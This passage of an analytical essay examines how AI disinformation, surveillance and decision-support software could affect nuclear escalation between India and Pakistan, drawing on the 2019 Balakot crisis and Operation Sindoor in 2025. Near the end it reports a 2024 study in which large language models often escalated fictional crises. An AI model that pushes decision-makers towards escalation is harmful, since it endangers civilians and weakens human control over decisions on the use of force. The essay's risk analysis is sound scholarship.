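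Opinion on YouTube was becoming calmer on the day the two countries' air forces fought, so leaders were not simply following it. But people who comment in English on YouTube are not typical Indian or Pakistani voters, and the analysis left out more than half of the comments, many of them in Hindi or Urdu. The researchers could also identify a country for only 2% of users, from phrases such as "I am from".

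Neither study can show that online hostility influenced the two governments. Leaders and the public were reacting to the same events, so anger and military action could rise together without one causing the other. To show influence, a historian would need evidence from inside the government, such as a record of ministers choosing a harsher response because of public anger. Even that would not show that false information was responsible. The two studies measured which side people took, not whether what they wrote was true, and much of the anger in India was a response to a real attack.

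### AI-made fakes in May 2025

AI-made disinformation did appear in the larger conflict of May 2025. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that a later SIPRI paper, *Addressing Multi-Domain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, found that it had distorted perceptions of the battlefield. The paper warns that this "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with a nuclear confrontation possible. In 2019, by contrast, the best-documented falsehoods and exaggerations came from governments and unnamed officials and required no AI.

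The warning is about what could have happened. The fighting in 2025 stopped after four days, and commanders and ministers may not have acted on the distorted picture of the battlefield. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) reports an earlier SIPRI warning about both disinformation and attacks on military sites connected with nuclear weapons. The attacks would have alarmed the other side even if every report about them had been accurate, so it is hard to say how much the disinformation added to the alarm.

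Some evidence also suggests that online argument changed less than the technology did. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) studied 305,217 comments about six events, from the Pulwama bombing to India's military operation in May 2025. They used an AI model, GPT-5.2, to label whether each comment's tone was positive or negative and how it explained the conflict, for example as a matter of security, religion or harm to civilians.

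The discussion after Pulwama had almost the same mix of explanations and tone as the discussion in May 2025. The two were 0.007 apart on a scale where zero means no difference, while Pulwama was 0.206 from the discussion in August 2019, when India revoked the special constitutional status of its part of Kashmir. The kind of event therefore seems to have shaped the discussion more than the year did, even though AI-made fakes had become common between Pulwama and May 2025.

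The fakes may still have been harmful. Khare and colleagues did not measure how many comments repeated false claims, and only one of the ten Reddit communities they studied was aligned with Pakistan. People could also have come to believe more false claims while still arguing in the same terms as before. A fake can also be dangerous without changing public opinion if it briefly deceives a key official.

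At the Colombo workshop, some participants doubted that terrorists would use AI to provoke a war between nuclear powers, and Topychkanov left open who would. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 shows that someone was willing to try with only a telephone. Cloning a foreign minister's voice would make a similar call more convincing. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) points out that India and Pakistan have no system for sharing suspected AI-made content or checking doubtful reports with each other. It proposes a joint mechanism for handling digital crises, which would have to work even if the two prime ministers were not speaking, as in February 2019.

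## Would AI-enabled surveillance and faster decisions make such a crisis more dangerous?

AI would probably add the most danger once the two countries had started shooting, when commanders have minutes or less to judge what a sensor has detected. It would matter less to the first decision to attack, which took India twelve days in 2019 and fifteen in 2025. Better surveillance could also calm a crisis by showing each side what the other is doing, though the events of 2019 only weakly support this.

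### Topychkanov's escalation ladder

In SIPRI's 2020 volume, Topychkanov divided a possible war in South Asia into five stages and considered what AI could do at each. He expected AI to play only a supporting role at first.

| Stage | What happens | Role of AI | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Manoeuvring and military signals before a crisis | Autonomous surveillance helps leaders assess the other side; deploying dual-capable weapons, some of them autonomous, sends a signal | Threats after the Pulwama bombing |
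| "Hot" warfare | Covert operations or surgical strikes | Surveillance supports covert operations; armed drones play a key part in attacks | The Balakot raid, which used piloted aircraft |
| Conventional war | Mobilisation and a precautionary nuclear alert | As above, with more reliance on nuclear early warning and strategic command systems | Indian naval forces at full readiness, but no ground invasion or known nuclear alert |
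| Major conventional war | Complete mobilisation, airstrikes on military targets and a full nuclear alert | As in conventional war | Pakistani airstrikes near Indian military sites, without the rest |
| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration to all-out attacks on cities | Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal all operate | Did not happen |

The Balakot raid fits the "hot" warfare stage. India's air chief also placed it below conventional war, within the "sub-conventional conflict boundary", according to the Stimson Center. Pakistan's response the next day is harder to place. Airstrikes near military sites resemble major conventional war, but neither country had gone through the mobilisation and nuclear alert that Topychkanov's ladder puts before that stage. Pakistan had also drawn attention to its nuclear command within hours of Balakot.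 He allows for such early signals, noting that in earlier crises they sometimes came during the "hot" stage or even before it. His ladder is more useful for listing what AI might do than for predicting the order of events.

### Finding hidden weapons and raising false alarms

A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. Pakistan protects its missiles by hiding and moving them. Akhtar cites an estimate that it operates six types of road-mobile missile able to carry nuclear warheads. To hit a mobile launcher, an attacker has to know its current location. Satellites and drones can collect images, and AI can search them for vehicles shaped like launchers, learn where launchers usually stop and predict where they will go next. Human analysts can do the same work, but not quickly enough to watch a whole country.

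Sahar Khan argues in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026) that AI-enabled surveillance could push leaders to act first even if humans keep complete control of nuclear weapons. Leaders who think the other side can find their bases and missile units may fear losing them at the start of a war. Khan is an independent analyst who formerly worked on South Asia at the Stimson Center.

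But in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, June 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer point out that an attacker that had found its enemy's nuclear weapons would still need enough weapons of its own to destroy many hardened and scattered targets. They think large and varied arsenals will therefore probably survive in the near term, though they are less confident about smaller ones, including those of India and Pakistan. Even so, if an Indian attack missed a few Pakistani missiles, Pakistan could use them to destroy several Indian cities.

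Pakistan's fear could be dangerous even if it was exaggerated. Pakistan might overestimate Indian surveillance and move its missiles out of their bases early in a crisis, which could provoke an Indian first strike in Pellegrino and Lewis's scenario. Sial points out that secrecy about military AI makes such misjudgements worse.

Topychkanov's more immediate worry is that immature sensors will raise false alarms, which officers might have no time to check before responding. Even a fairly reliable system would produce mostly false alarms if real attacks were rare. Suppose a system checked for attack preparations once a day and raised a false alarm on one day in 500. It would give about seven false alarms in ten years. If the other side prepared one attack in that time and the system detected it, seven of the eight alarms would be false. During a crisis an alarm is more likely to be true, but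 leaders are also more afraid of ignoring a real one.

The same technology could help each country interpret the other's actions correctly. Topychkanov suggests combining AI-enabled satellite imagery with an agreement like the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed states in Europe and North America to fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. India and Pakistan had no such agreement in 2019, but commercial satellites photographed the site of the Balakot raid.

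### What the Balakot images settled

The first analysis, DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019), appeared on 28 February, while Pakistan was still holding the pilot. DFRLab, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources, compared satellite images from before and after the raid. It found impacts only in woodland and could not confirm that any bomb had reached the religious school at the site. Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019), a Reuters report, describes sharper images from 4 March that show at least six buildings standing.

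The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identified three impact sites, all at similar distances from the likely targets and in almost the same direction. India had reportedly used the SPICE 2000, an Israeli guided bomb that normally lands within about three metres of its target, so three similar misses suggested a mistake in the target data. One possible but unproven explanation is that two measures of height were confused. Satellite navigation measures height from a mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps measure it from sea level, and in that part of Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. Bombs aimed 33 metres too high could have flown over the hilltop buildings and landed in the valley.

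Indian commentators rejected the Australian explanation. An article in ThePrint argued that the bombs would have fallen at an angle of at least 80 degrees, and that their guidance also used aerial photographs and satellite images. On flat ground, a height error of 33 metres would move the impact of a bomb falling at 80 degrees by only about six metres (33 ÷ tan 80°). The slope would increase this error, but DFRLab put the craters about 100 metres from the nearest buildings. A steep descent therefore makes that explanation much less likely, though it does not explain why the craters were in the woods.

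India's air force said its bombs hit the buildings. Supporters of this account say the air force used a version of the bomb that makes a small hole in the roof and kills the people inside without knocking the building down. According to Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019), the air force gave the government twelve radar images that it said showed the holes. FORCE's *Only time will tell whether the Balakot air strikes were a gamechanger* quotes an account from the Paris Air Show in June 2019, where marketing staff for the French Rafale fighter showed another magazine photocopies of satellite images with three holes in the roof of one building. When asked, one of the staff said they didn't think the picture could have been altered but weren't certain.

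The public images undercut India's claim to have killed a very large number of militants, but they could not show who had been inside the buildings or whether India had missed on purpose. AI could have found the craters faster and compared the roofs more thoroughly, but it could not have determined how much damage India had meant to do, which mattered more to Pakistan's decision about how to respond. SIPRI similarly distinguishes solving puzzles, which AI does well, from predicting intentions or national resolve, which it does badly. The images also came too late to influence Pakistan's retaliation on 27 February.

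Clear evidence can make restraint harder. Pakistan could ignore India's 2016 raid partly because it could deny that anything had happened. In May 2025, India released satellite images and video of its strikes the same morning. Chaudhuri (2025), writing that day in *Indian Airstrikes in Pakistan*, attributed the release to the doubts about Balakot and said it would be almost impossible for Pakistan to hold back. Better images would therefore help most if a government could study them privately, before either side had staked its reputation on them.

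### The helicopter that India shot down

On 27 February 2019, while the Indian and Pakistani air forces were fighting, an Indian Mi-17 helicopter took off from Srinagar in Indian-administered Kashmir. An Indian missile hit it within ten minutes, according to The Week (2020). The crash killed all six air force personnel on board and a civilian. *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019), a parliamentary answer from India's Ministry of Defence, called the incident "mistaken fratricide".

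Air force sources said in ThePrint's *IAF chief admits Mi17 crash was a 'big mistake'* that the air defence unit had thought the helicopter might be a drone. The helicopter's transponder, which identifies friendly aircraft on radar, was switched off. ThePrint describes switching it off as the practice at the Srinagar base, but doing so broke a general order from air force headquarters. An officer told The Week that the air traffic controller had also failed to direct the helicopter to a safe zone.

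India's central air defence network had not marked the helicopter as hostile, and The Tribune reports that a human officer cleared the missile launch, so it would be wrong to blame automation for the launch. A court martial ordered the officer's dismissal in 2023, although The Wire reported that the sentence still needed confirmation and that a high court had stopped it from taking effect immediately.

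The accident can support either side of the argument about AI. A system that gave the missile crew the central network's information, and required them to explain any decision to overrule it, might have saved the helicopter. But a system trained to treat slow aircraft without transponders as drones could have made the same mistake faster, and at several bases at once. With either system, India would still have needed people to turn the transponders on.

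### Decision time and warning time

Arguments about AI and speed often confuse political decision time with tactical warning time. Political decision time is how long a government takes to decide whether to attack or retaliate. In 2019 India took twelve days and Pakistan about one. Tactical warning time is the time between detecting an incoming weapon and its arrival. In Topychkanov's volume, the Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda puts the flight time of ballistic missiles in South Asia at under ten minutes.

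If the software is fast and accurate, AI can give leaders more time to respond by helping officers identify a missile earlier in its flight, although the flight itself takes just as long. Sahar Khan worries that the other side's automation will also speed up its attacks, leaving commanders seconds to verify a threat and encouraging automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

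Faster software would still leave some questions unanswered. Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* quotes Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, on an Indian BrahMos missile that hit the Nur Khan air base in May 2025. He said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to determine whether the attack was nuclear. Sanaullah is a politician and was speaking on television, so the figure is not an official military estimate. But however long Pakistan had, AI could not have determined from a radar track alone what kind of warhead the missile was carrying.

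AI could shorten the time political leaders take to decide by producing target lists and military options sooner. An opinion article in Asia Times cites the recent war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which attackers using AI struck thousands of targets within days. But leaders can also use the time saved to deliberate longer instead of attacking sooner. They are less likely to take that extra time if they expect the other side to strike first.

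### The night of 27 February with a decision-support system

On the evening of 27 February 2019, Pakistan's army warned Western ambassadors about Indian missiles. Suppose its commanders had been using a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or suggests options to a human who decides. Suppose also that the system had reported that Indian missile units were preparing to fire.

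The report might have been a false alarm, perhaps because the software had mistaken a routine convoy for missile launchers, but it would have seemed to confirm what Pakistan had already heard. If both warnings had come from the same bad source, officers who could not see how the software worked might have counted one piece of evidence twice. Pakistan could then have fired conventional missiles first or moved its nuclear missiles out of their bases. But because the report was about preparations and not a launch, Pakistan's leaders would still have had time to telephone Washington or offer to return the pilot.

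A correct alarm could also have been dangerous. India may have readied missiles only to frighten Pakistan into releasing the pilot, but those preparations would have looked much like preparations for a real strike. After such an alarm, Pakistan might have released him sooner, or it might have moved its own missiles to protect them. An Indian system could then have correctly reported that movement, bringing both governments closer to war even though neither had received false information.

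An hour-long human check would have helped most with the false alarm, because officers could have compared the report with data from other sensors and asked foreign governments what they knew. In Pompeo's account of the nuclear scare, a few hours of American reassurance served the same purpose. If the alarm had been correct, the delay would have given India time to finish its preparations, but also given diplomats time to arrange the pilot's return.

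The risk of waiting depends on what a government might lose. A handful of conventional missiles could not have destroyed Pakistan's ability to retaliate, so Pakistan could have misjudged the attack for an hour and still responded. If Pakistan had believed that India could find and destroy its nuclear missiles, waiting would have seemed much riskier. Better Indian surveillance could therefore make Pakistan act faster even if Pakistan had no AI.

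An hour spent checking would not have stopped missiles already in the air, but it could have delayed retaliation until Pakistan knew what had hit it. In March 2022, in peacetime, India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. Janes reports that an Indian inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan did not fire back, but on the night of 27 February 2019 the same accident would have followed a threat of missile attack.

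### May 2025 and the claims about military AI

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India suspended a water-sharing treaty, closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistani military advisers. On 7 May, fifteen days after the attack, India struck nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in Operation Sindoor. The two countries then exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. India took three days longer to strike than it had in 2019, even though it had more military AI.

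The fighting in Operation Sindoor was much larger and faster than in 2019. Peri (2025) reports in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* that Pakistan launched more than 600 drones at once along India's western front. Most were small and meant to overwhelm and map India's air defences. India coordinated its response through the same central air defence network as in 2019, now linked to the army's own system. Nobody could investigate 600 drones one by one, so commanders have the strongest reason to rely on automation during attacks of this size.

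India also hit Pakistani airfields and command centres, a step near the top of Topychkanov's ladder, but neither side is known to have gone on nuclear alert. Akhtar notes that Pakistan did not even convene its National Command Authority, despite rumours that it would. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *What can be learned from the latest conflict between India and Pakistan?* (2025) thought that the pace of the airstrikes, some close to nuclear command sites, may have convinced major powers that the conflict was getting out of control.

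The most detailed claims about AI come from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during Operation Sindoor. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he says the army used 23 software applications to build a picture of the battlefield and assess damage. He says AI trained on 26 years of data about Pakistani movements predicted with 94% accuracy where guns and missile units would be along the border. He also says this shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and humans stayed in control.

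The 94% figure means little unless we know how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, and how often the system flagged a place where there was nothing. Predicting the position of border artillery is also easier than finding a nuclear missile hidden deep inside Pakistan. But a Pakistani planner could reasonably worry that the ability to locate artillery would lead to the ability to locate missiles.

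India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, later said that an Indian AI model had produced "phenomenal" results in a defence operation. NDTV's *At Davos, IT Minister Says Homegrown AI Played Key Role* took this to mean Sindoor, but noted that the government had not officially confirmed using AI there. Sahni's account is good evidence that the army used AI in Sindoor. No public evidence shows that AI changed a decision about whether to escalate or stop.

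### Politics, doctrine and proposals to reduce the risk

SIPRI's 2025 paper identifies software that advises people as a greater concern than machines that replace them. A recommendation can push an officer towards acting even if the officer cannot tell what it is based on. The paper cites a 2024 study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, often escalated fictional crises. Those models are now old, but the finding is relevant because Sahni said in October 2025 that the Indian Army expected to have its own military language model within about six months.

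Chernavskikh and Palayer also write that India's no-first-use policy and its practice of storing warheads separately from launchers would slow any move towards nuclear use, giving people time to discover a mistake. Sial writes that Pakistan also keeps warheads and launchers apart, but she expects this to become impossible for nuclear weapons at sea.

Others give politics and doctrine more weight than technology. Topychkanov argues that political goals should determine nuclear policy and that new technology should serve those goals. India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, said there was room for conventional fighting in 2025 because India had a no-first-use policy, chose militant targets and decided not to seize territory, none of which required AI. But Chauhan also said that governments have become more willing to use force because precise weapons cause little collateral damage and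 short conflicts can achieve political aims. If AI makes strikes look less damaging and easier to control, it could affect leaders' decision to use force, even if they still take two weeks to make it.

Sahar Khan proposes measures that would not require a broad arms control treaty:

- Both governments would publicly promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control.
- A hotline for drone incidents would let them quickly clarify who had launched what.
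- Air defence crews would get a second confirmation before automated systems engaged a wider set of targets during an unclear alert.
- Each side would informally agree not to use cyberattacks against systems close to the other's nuclear command.

The promise about human control would be the easiest to make, since neither country supports autonomous nuclear launch, but it would not stop bad information from reaching the human. The second confirmation addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the Mi-17. It would work only if crews followed it under pressure, and at Srinagar they ignored existing rules. Commanders would also be tempted to skip it during a mass drone attack.

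India and Pakistan already have several agreements to reduce nuclear risks. They exchange lists of nuclear sites every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them, and another agreement requires them to notify each other of missile tests. Topychkanov points out that none of these agreements includes a way to verify compliance. Meegoda wants new ones to be legally binding and suggests permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. He warns, however, that even good measures could collapse without progress on the border disputes. The May 2025 ceasefire came through direct contact between the two armies' heads of military operations, but Akhtar considers that channel too weak to have stopped the fighting without American diplomacy.
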